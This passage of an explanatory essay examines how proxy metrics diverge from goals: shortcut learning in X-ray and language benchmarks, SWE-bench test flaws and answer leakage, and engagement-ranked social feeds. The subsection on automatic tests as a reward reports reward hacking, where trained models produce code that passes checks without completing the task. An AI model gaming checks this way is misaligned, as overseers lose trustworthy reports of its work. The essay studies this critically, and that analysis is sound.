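As an X-ray's source became more informative about pneumonia, the test score rose a great deal and performance elsewhere seems to have fallen. The Indiana results are uncertain, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but performance there clearly did not rise with the test score. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The hospital did predict pneumonia in the test data, but that relation disappeared when the network was used on patients from a third site.

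Testing at another hospital exposed this problem, but it can miss similar ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that COVID-19 detectors relied on similar clues, and they warn that good results on outside data do not prove that a network has learned to recognize the disease. In a possible example from Zech and colleagues, patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube as part of their treatment. A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital yet miss patients who have not yet been treated.

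### Transfer to other tasks

ImageNet accuracy still had great practical value. Most developers adapted a network trained on ImageNet to their own task, as Zech and colleagues did, and never needed it to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The network's performance after adaptation would be a better proxy for this use.

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 image classification datasets other than ImageNet. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new tasks was 0.96 when they retrained the whole network, and 0.99 when they kept it fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. These correlations are far higher than any that BLEU or ROUGE achieved for single texts, and they mean that years of competition over ImageNet also improved systems for tasks outside the competition.

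The relation has exceptions, even in that study. Some common training tricks raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the networks much less useful for other tasks when their weights were kept fixed. On two small datasets with very similar classes, starting from an ImageNet network was barely better than training from scratch.

The choice of datasets matters too. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the 12 datasets resembled ImageNet, and CLIP's advantage over earlier systems roughly doubled when they used a more varied set of 27. One of its larger gains was in recognizing German traffic signs. ImageNet puts all street signs in a single class, so training on it doesn't teach a network to tell them apart.

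In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. On several of the datasets, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better. For some tasks, altering the training images improved performance even when using a better network did not.

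These results are compatible because gains in ImageNet accuracy carried over well to photographs like those people post online, but less reliably to images from satellites and wildlife cameras. Kornblith worked on both studies, so the second is better read as a correction to the first than as a competing result.

### Labels and robustness in 2026

ImageNet remains the most commonly reported test in image recognition, and the best scores now exceed 90%, which is high enough that errors in the labels matter a great deal. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators, helped by AI models, to relabel all 50,000 test images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and the original label often depended on the search term that had found the photograph. For example,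 a picture of a desk with a keyboard, a phone and a mouse was labeled only "computer mouse".

When images with no valid object are left out, EVA-02, the most accurate network tested, scored 91.33% on the original labels and 91.38% on the corrected ones. A system that always named an object in the picture would have scored at most 91.4% on the original labels, because the rest of them were wrong. EVA-02 nearly matched that score despite making errors on more than 8% of the images by the corrected labels. The published figures imply that it agreed with the original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images where that label was wrong. It had presumably learned some of the labellers' mistakes from the training images.

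General-purpose models, which are not trained specifically for ImageNet, gained much more from the correction. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, so the old labels had exaggerated EVA-02's lead over it by about five points.

Robustness has improved, though unevenly. EfficientNetV2, an older type of network, scored 9.8 points lower on toys, drawings and other renditions than on single-label images in general. EVA-02 scored 4.2 points lower and GPT-5.4 only 2.3 points lower, but there were only 410 renditions, so GPT-5.4's drop could easily be due to chance. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models that combine vision and language on several kinds of task, still concludes that their image-processing components need robustness that generalizes better.

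Volkov and colleagues also cut out every labelled object and tested the models on the pieces. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 58.0% on the pieces, while that of Gemma 4, a general-purpose model from Google, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. Many of the pieces were tiny, which put EVA-02 at a disadvantage because it had trained on whole photographs. With larger pieces that included more of the background, EVA-02 led Gemma 4 by 12 points.

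## Language and coding benchmarks passed without the intended skill

The pneumonia network scored well partly because it could recognize the hospital an X-ray came from. Researchers found similar clues in tests of language understanding and traced many of them to the people who wrote the questions.

### Inference without the premise

In *natural language inference*, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock", and a reader has to count the people to see why. The goal is to build systems that understand what a text implies, and the proxy metric is the share of pairs that a system labels correctly.

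To build SNLI and MNLI, two standard natural language inference datasets, crowd workers read premises and wrote three hypotheses for each, one per label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly and about 53% of MNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

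The classifier could do this because the workers wrote each type of sentence in predictable ways. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate something, so the worker given the premise about bamboo sticks wrote that the woman "is not taking money for any of her sticks". An easy way to write a neutral sentence is to add a motive, in this case "to help provide for her family". For entailments, workers often replaced a specific word with a vaguer one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions probably encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Cats were common in SNLI's contradictions, presumably because so many of the premises were about dogs.

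Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns *annotation artefacts*. Each label is correct, but the patterns make the labels easier to guess than they should be. A system trained on hundreds of thousands of such pairs will learn the patterns because doing so lowers its error rate.

They then split the test sets into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three published systems scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The lower scores are still about twice what guessing would give, so the system was using more than the hypothesis. The hard pairs are also a harsh test, because many contain cues that point to the wrong label.

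Deleting the easy pairs would not have fixed the datasets. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make the word a sign that a pair is not a contradiction.

### HANS and word overlap

A system that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that supported this rule and 261 that contradicted it. The rule was therefore right 89% of the time it applied.

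They built a test called HANS around three versions of the shortcut:

| The system answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

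McCoy and colleagues tested four systems trained on MNLI, including BERT, the strongest at the time, on 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In half of the pairs the hypothesis follows from the premise, and in the other half it does not. All four systems got nearly every entailment right, but their accuracy on the other half was mostly below 10%, where random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair that only swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

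Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists scored 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on examples with and without entailment, so their mistakes did not come from the models' shortcut of inferring entailment from shared words.

BERT could evidently learn to avoid the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to the training data, enlarging it by about 8%, and BERT then did very well on HANS. Its score on MNLI only rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. The two versions were almost indistinguishable by benchmark score, as were the 50 image networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained. However, BERT may have partly memorized the templates. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT did well on several of them but scored 0% on one.

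HANS shows which rule a system follows, but not how often that rule causes errors in ordinary text, where such pairs are rare. The failure is easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on HANS pairs of the first type where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

### Distracting sentences

Reading comprehension had a similar problem. In SQuAD, a system reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a question by selecting a span of words from it. Answers are scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answer. By 2017, the best system had reached 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people.

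Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. It looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A program changes key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the right type, such as "Central Park".
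3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

Jia and Liang tested question-answering systems by adding a distracting sentence to the paragraphs the systems had to read. One paragraph said that John Elway had won a Super Bowl at 38. After they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading system answered "Jeff Dean" when asked who had been 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Across sixteen published systems, such additions lowered the average F1 score from 75.4 to 36.4.

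That drop is somewhat inflated, because the procedure tried up to five distracting sentences per question and kept the one that hurt the system most. People's scores also fell under this rule, from 92.6 to 79.5, since anyone is more likely to make at least one mistake in five attempts than in one. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people lost only 3.4 points, to 89.2. The sixteen systems averaged 46.6, still a drop of about 29 points. Many apparently selected the sentence that best matched the question's wording, which works well for most Wikipedia paragraphs.

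### Current models on these tests

Large language models do much better on HANS without any special training. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 82%, while BERT trained on MNLI scored 52%. Newer models may still use the cues in the older datasets.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models on sentence pairs from which they had removed every noun. People find many of these pairs difficult or impossible to label. OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3% on complete MNLI pairs, 56 points above chance, and kept 70% of that margin without nouns. Models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their margin on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues.

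Memorization could also explain this, because MNLI has been online for years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore collected new pairs that no model could have seen, some in MNLI's style and others written to avoid its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, every model kept more of its margin on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more of their margin on the pairs written to avoid the cues.

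So current models use the cues when they have little other information. But they don't always need them, since all eight scored between 93% and 98% on the complete pairs written without cues. (The sample was small, with only 148 pairs, most of them checked by one volunteer.) A model could therefore score highly on MNLI with or without using the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models also give away the label, so having models write the questions does not solve the problem.

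Irrelevant text still distracts at least some recent models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took eleven existing tests and added text that resembled each question but did not help to answer it. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, fell from 77.8 to 48.0. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores; the ordinary average fell from 80 to 57. The effect varied widely by task. Scores fell from 84 to 33 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

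Irrelevant material does less harm in more structured tasks. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on short logic puzzles with irrelevant rules added. Most models remained stable with 32 such rules, and some made no errors even with 128.

### How SWE-bench scores a code change

Programming seems to offer a much better metric, because a computer can run the code and check the result. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from the history of twelve open-source Python projects. In these projects, someone reports a problem (an *issue*), and a developer proposes a code change (a *pull request*). The *maintainers* review the change and decide whether to merge it into the official version.

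OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this history becomes a test. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and must write its own change. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, to confirm that the change has not broken anything the tests cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

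OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and in 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that most are simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

A good change has to pass the tests, but maintainers also want code that they can read and modify later, that follows the project's conventions and that leaves unrelated parts alone. They usually expect documentation and new tests as well. An automatic grader that only runs the tests doesn't check for any of this, and it also misses bugs in cases that the original developer never thought to test.

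### Whether maintainers would accept the changes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice measured how much these omissions matter. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, but METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged that none could be merged as it was.

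| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The percentages are very rough because the last column covers only four changes. Still, apart from the core function, the problems were about as common in changes that passed as in those that failed, so the test result was a poor guide to whether a change had them. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a maintainer. Both projects have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

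In the second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of SWE-bench's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. All the changes had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change, and they were told not to reject one for lacking new tests.

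Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejections were about style or project conventions, but in others the change broke other code or did not fix the problem.

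The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because they had a single attempt, while a human developer normally revises after getting comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults. But the study does show that a model scoring 60% on SWE-bench Verified could not necessarily resolve 60% of such issues to a maintainer's satisfaction.

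### Flawed tests and leaked answers

The tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

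This works out to 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and failed these would score 83.6%, so the best published score at the time, 80.9%, left hardly any room for real improvement.

Some models were nevertheless passing flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, enough to add six points to a score. On one task, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and linked it to a later version of the software. Its training data had presumably included information about the fix. OpenAI then tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that each could reproduce some tasks or solutions from memory.

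These examples prove that answers had leaked, but they do not show how many points the leaks added. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development, and it stopped reporting the score. That conclusion is reasonable for the last six points of progress, from 74.9% to 80.9%, but it is a much weaker argument against the earlier gains, which OpenAI regarded as a strong signal.

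OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The top score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are also broken. If so, at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of these passes may be legitimate, since a correct solution can match an overly strict test by chance.

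### Automatic tests as a reward

Developers also use automatic tests as the reward in reinforcement learning, which puts the tests under much stronger optimization pressure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that such checks are objective but narrow, so training can favour outputs that satisfy the check without doing the task. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples of such outputs in its evaluations of leading models.

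How often incomplete code passes depends on the model and the tests. In METR's 2025 study, one of the four changes that passed the tests lacked the core function. Four changes are too few to estimate a rate, and the agent could not see the tests, so it may have left the function out by mistake. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives a better idea of how often tests would let an incomplete fix pass. Its human reviewers judged this to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%. A model trained on similar tasks would sometimes earn the full reward for unfinished work.

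### How much of a gain carries over

Language models may have become much better at coding even if the benchmarks are flawed, since flaws in a test set cannot explain the large projects the models have helped complete. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in a similar way, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months.

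Rewriting an existing program suits AI because the old program shows in detail what the new one should do. Developers can compare the two automatically, and passing that comparison is an unusually close proxy for the goal. For most other software work, someone first has to decide what the software should do, and tests written in advance cover only part of that.

The dispute is therefore about how much of a rise in scores carries over to other work. METR's maintainers accepted more changes from newer models, but their adjusted acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR considers this weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a very large margin of error, when the comparison includes only the leading model of each period.

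METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes successfully half the time. This rose from 4 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when judged by the automatic tests, about a twelvefold increase, but only from 2 minutes to 8, a fourfold increase, when judged by the maintainers. METR considers the gap between the two measures reliable but warns that the estimates are too noisy to compare their growth. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, before either of the rewrites.

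## Engagement as the target of recommender systems

In the cases so far, someone wrote down the right answers in advance, as a reference translation, a label or a set of tests. A *recommender system*, a program that decides which posts, videos or films to show each person, has no such answers. It is meant to choose things worth that person's time, and only that person can judge whether it has. Platforms seldom ask people for that judgment. Instead, they record *engagement*, such as clicking, watching, liking and commenting, and use it as a proxy metric.

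Economists call what people say they want a *stated preference*, and what their behaviour suggests they want a *revealed preference*. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences.

### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens a social media app, a fast program first narrows millions of posts down to a manageable number, about 1,500 at Twitter in 2023. A larger model then does the ranking:

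1. It predicts the probability that this user will take each of several actions on each post.
2. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen for that action.
3. It adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's system used ten such predictions in April 2023, including whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Twitter published its weights that spring, and the table below applies four of them to two imaginary tweets.

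| Action | Weight | Photograph of a friend's dog | Provocative political claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 4% |
| Mute, block or "show less often" | −74 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| **Score** | | **0.21** | **0.44** |

*The percentages are invented probabilities that the user will take each action.*

The political claim ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph as the claim, and four times as likely to mute or block the claim's author as the photograph's. Most of the claim's score comes from replies. If the weight for replies were 1, the photograph would rank first by a wide margin.

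The predictions can be very accurate, because the company can check them against billions of recorded actions. But the company cannot learn from those records how much a reply is worth compared with a like. People have to choose the weights, and in doing so they turn an underspecified goal into a formula. Companies then usually compare versions of the formula in *A/B tests*, which give different versions to random groups of users and measure how the groups behave.

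Recommender systems put strong optimization pressure on engagement. Each refresh of the feed is a best-of-n selection from about 1,500 posts, and people who post soon learn what does well.

### Star ratings and the Netflix Prize

Recommender systems had other targets before engagement. In 2006, Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own program. It released about 100 million ratings of one to five stars. Netflix scored entries by their *root mean squared error*, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Its own program had an error of about 0.95 stars. In 2009, a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with an error of 0.857, using a blend of hundreds of models.

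Netflix never deployed the winning blend. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, wrote on the company's technology blog in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. Netflix was already using two methods from an earlier prize-winning entry, which together had an error of 0.88. They achieved about three quarters of the total improvement with a small fraction of the complexity.

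Rating error had also become a worse proxy. It counts a mistake about a film nobody would choose as heavily as one about the film at the top of the screen. Netflix had also moved into streaming, so it could now see what people played and whether they finished it. Carlos Gomez-Uribe, who led its work on recommendations, told *Wired* in 2013 that what people played had proved more useful in tests than predicted ratings.

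### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on. Viewers see only a title and thumbnail before they click, so this rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that people kept watching. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of recommendations, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change anyway, because it considered watch time a better sign of value to viewers.

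Watch time was probably a better target than clicks, since people judge a video better after watching some of it than before. But it favours long videos. Someone fixing a dripping tap would rather have a two-minute explanation than a twenty-minute one, yet the longer video can add ten times as much watch time.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site.

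In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* used internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied to report how the company had turned this goal into points. A like was worth one point. A reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, was worth five, as was a reshare without added text. A substantial comment was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how closely the two people were connected.

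Under these weights, a holiday photograph with 25 likes scored lower than a post with one long, furious comment. A comment shows that someone cared enough to write, but a condolence and an insult can each add the same 30 points.

According to the *Journal*, Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation and violent or toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from about half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. If the parties did adapt their posts to the ranking, this is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. However, political parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their tone, and Facebook denied that the new ranking had caused the division.

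A later reversal is better evidence. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut the weight of the angry reaction in steps, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active on the site as before. At least part of the harm had therefore not increased engagement, the company's own measure.

### A model of impulse and reflection

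Platforms sell more advertisements when visits are longer, but *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could make the same mistakes. The paper compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it to be kind, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

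In their model, each person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the person really wants. Four numbers describe a visit to the platform:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side, while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
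- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see one more. The paper calls this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective side has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase, the person would like to leave but keeps going for as long as the impulse holds. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the person gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Therefore:

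expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective side decides not to visit at all.

Suppose that v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The first phase then lasts ten items and is worth 5. The platform tries out more and more moreish content, which raises p and leaves the other numbers unchanged:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
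| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (the person stays away) |

From the first row to the fourth, visits get 40% longer and the person's benefit falls by 80%. An A/B test would show steady gains until the person suddenly quit.

The platform could also have reached 14 items per visit by finding content that stays interesting for longer. Raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93, with p at zero, gives the same average visit length and a utility of 7. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the platform cannot tell the two cases apart from people's behaviour during a visit.

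Content that makes people want more may also be more enjoyable. If each item's value is 1.5 + p instead of 1.5, utility at first rises with engagement, from 5 for a ten-item visit to 9.7 for one of about 12 items, then falls, reaching zero at about 24 items. This is overoptimization, and it happens without any change in the metric or the users.

Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their theoretical model to data from a real platform. It may be too optimistic, because in it the reflective side decides whether to start each visit, whereas many people open an app out of habit.

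In the model, people's tastes are also fixed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, considered what happens if recommendations can change them. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them. A system trained to maximize engagement over a long period can therefore get more of it by shifting people towards those tastes. In a simulation, recommenders trained with reinforcement learning pushed nearly everyone's preferences to the same place. Recommenders that optimized only one step ahead had a weaker version of the same effect.

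Carroll and colleagues then trained a recommender with a penalty for moving people away from the tastes they would have developed if shown random items. It still generated engagement, and it did better than the other two recommenders on the paper's measure of unwanted influence. The users were simulated, so the result shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how much real platforms change people's tastes.

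### What 806 Twitter users said about their feeds

To find out whether real feeds depart from what people want, Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and hid those tweets from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a chronological feed would show. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

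Angry tweets might be common simply because people follow angry accounts. Whom they follow affects both the ranked and the chronological feed, so a difference between the two suggests that the ranking caused it.

| Effect of engagement ranking | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
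| Hostility towards the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

*Differences from the chronological feed, in standard deviations. Participants answered the questions about partisanship and the two sides only for political tweets.*

By a common convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more sadness (0.22) and anxiety (0.23). Readers felt slightly happier, but also slightly angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted the increase in happiness but expected the other three emotions to decrease, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring people back. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, instead of the participants, judged the tweets' content.

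The last row compares engagement with what users wanted to see. Twitter's A/B tests had shown that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the platform. Yet users wanted to see the selected tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted to see the selected political tweets less than the chronological political tweets. The ranking therefore presumably did somewhat better than the chronological feed at choosing tweets on other subjects. People often reply to political tweets because they disagree with them, which may be why engagement was such a poor measure of which political tweets they wanted to see.

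The study is limited because its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling past them. It also captured each feed at a single moment. If the ranking had already led authors to write angrier tweets, both feeds would contain more of them, and the comparison would understate the ranking's effect.

### Ranking by stated preference

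Milli and colleagues also built a new feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty the person had rated. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed and was less partisan and less hostile.

The new feed, which reflected what people had asked for, was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

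This trade-off may be avoidable. The researchers had broken ties between equally rated tweets at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without adding more from the reader's own side. They could not test whether people would welcome polite tweets from their opponents, because they had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. The trade-off may also be specific to politics. They cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues in which ranking by stated preference showed people *less* content from their own racial or religious group.

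Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, looked at how young adults explain the difference between what they want and what they do. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 and measured the quality of news by the reliability of its source. Of the 38 people who passed the other screening steps, 34 showed a gap between their stated and revealed preferences. The researchers excluded the four who didn't and interviewed 20 of the 34, who said they wanted good information but often engaged with poor posts.

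The participants then designed a news feed for an imaginary person. They rated their own feeds as more satisfying than one built to maximize engagement, and their feeds used more reliable sources. But people tend to like what they have made themselves, and choosing news for someone else is likely to bring out high-minded preferences. Still, the participants included posts that their imaginary reader would find entertaining or relevant, rather than choosing only the most respectable sources.

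### Experiments on real feeds

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test whether turning off engagement ranking makes people less angry at their political opponents. Around the 2020 US presidential election, they gave a random selection of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. The study was published as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

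The researchers found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on political polarization, including how people felt about the other party. People spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than with engagement ranking.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later noted that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so Meta's usual ranking might have done worse in the comparison. The experiment also changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so it could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed and politicians and publishers adapted.

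Two recent experiments did find political effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025, *Science*) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved them up or down. Moving them down made users feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made users about two points colder.

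In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's views on some issues, such as the war in Ukraine, more conservative. It had no significant effect on how people felt about the other party. Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. People who had seen the algorithmic feed had followed more conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch.

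These findings conflict less than they appear to. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much of one kind of post people saw, while replacing the whole ranking changes many things at once, and some of them, such as less incivility and more untrustworthy news, may cancel out. The lasting effect of follows also suggests that switching off an algorithm doesn't reliably show what it has already done. This weakens the reassuring result from 2020, because those users had spent years with engagement ranking before the experiment began.

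### What engagement gets right

When a lawyer asked Zuckerberg in court about keeping young people on Instagram, he gave the classic revealed-preference defence: if people weren't having a good experience, "why would they keep using the product?" In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, this argument holds when p, the probability that impulse keeps a user going after each item, is zero. It partly holds when p is higher, because people whose visits make them worse off on average eventually stay away. Whether someone comes back next month is therefore better evidence of value than how long they stayed today.

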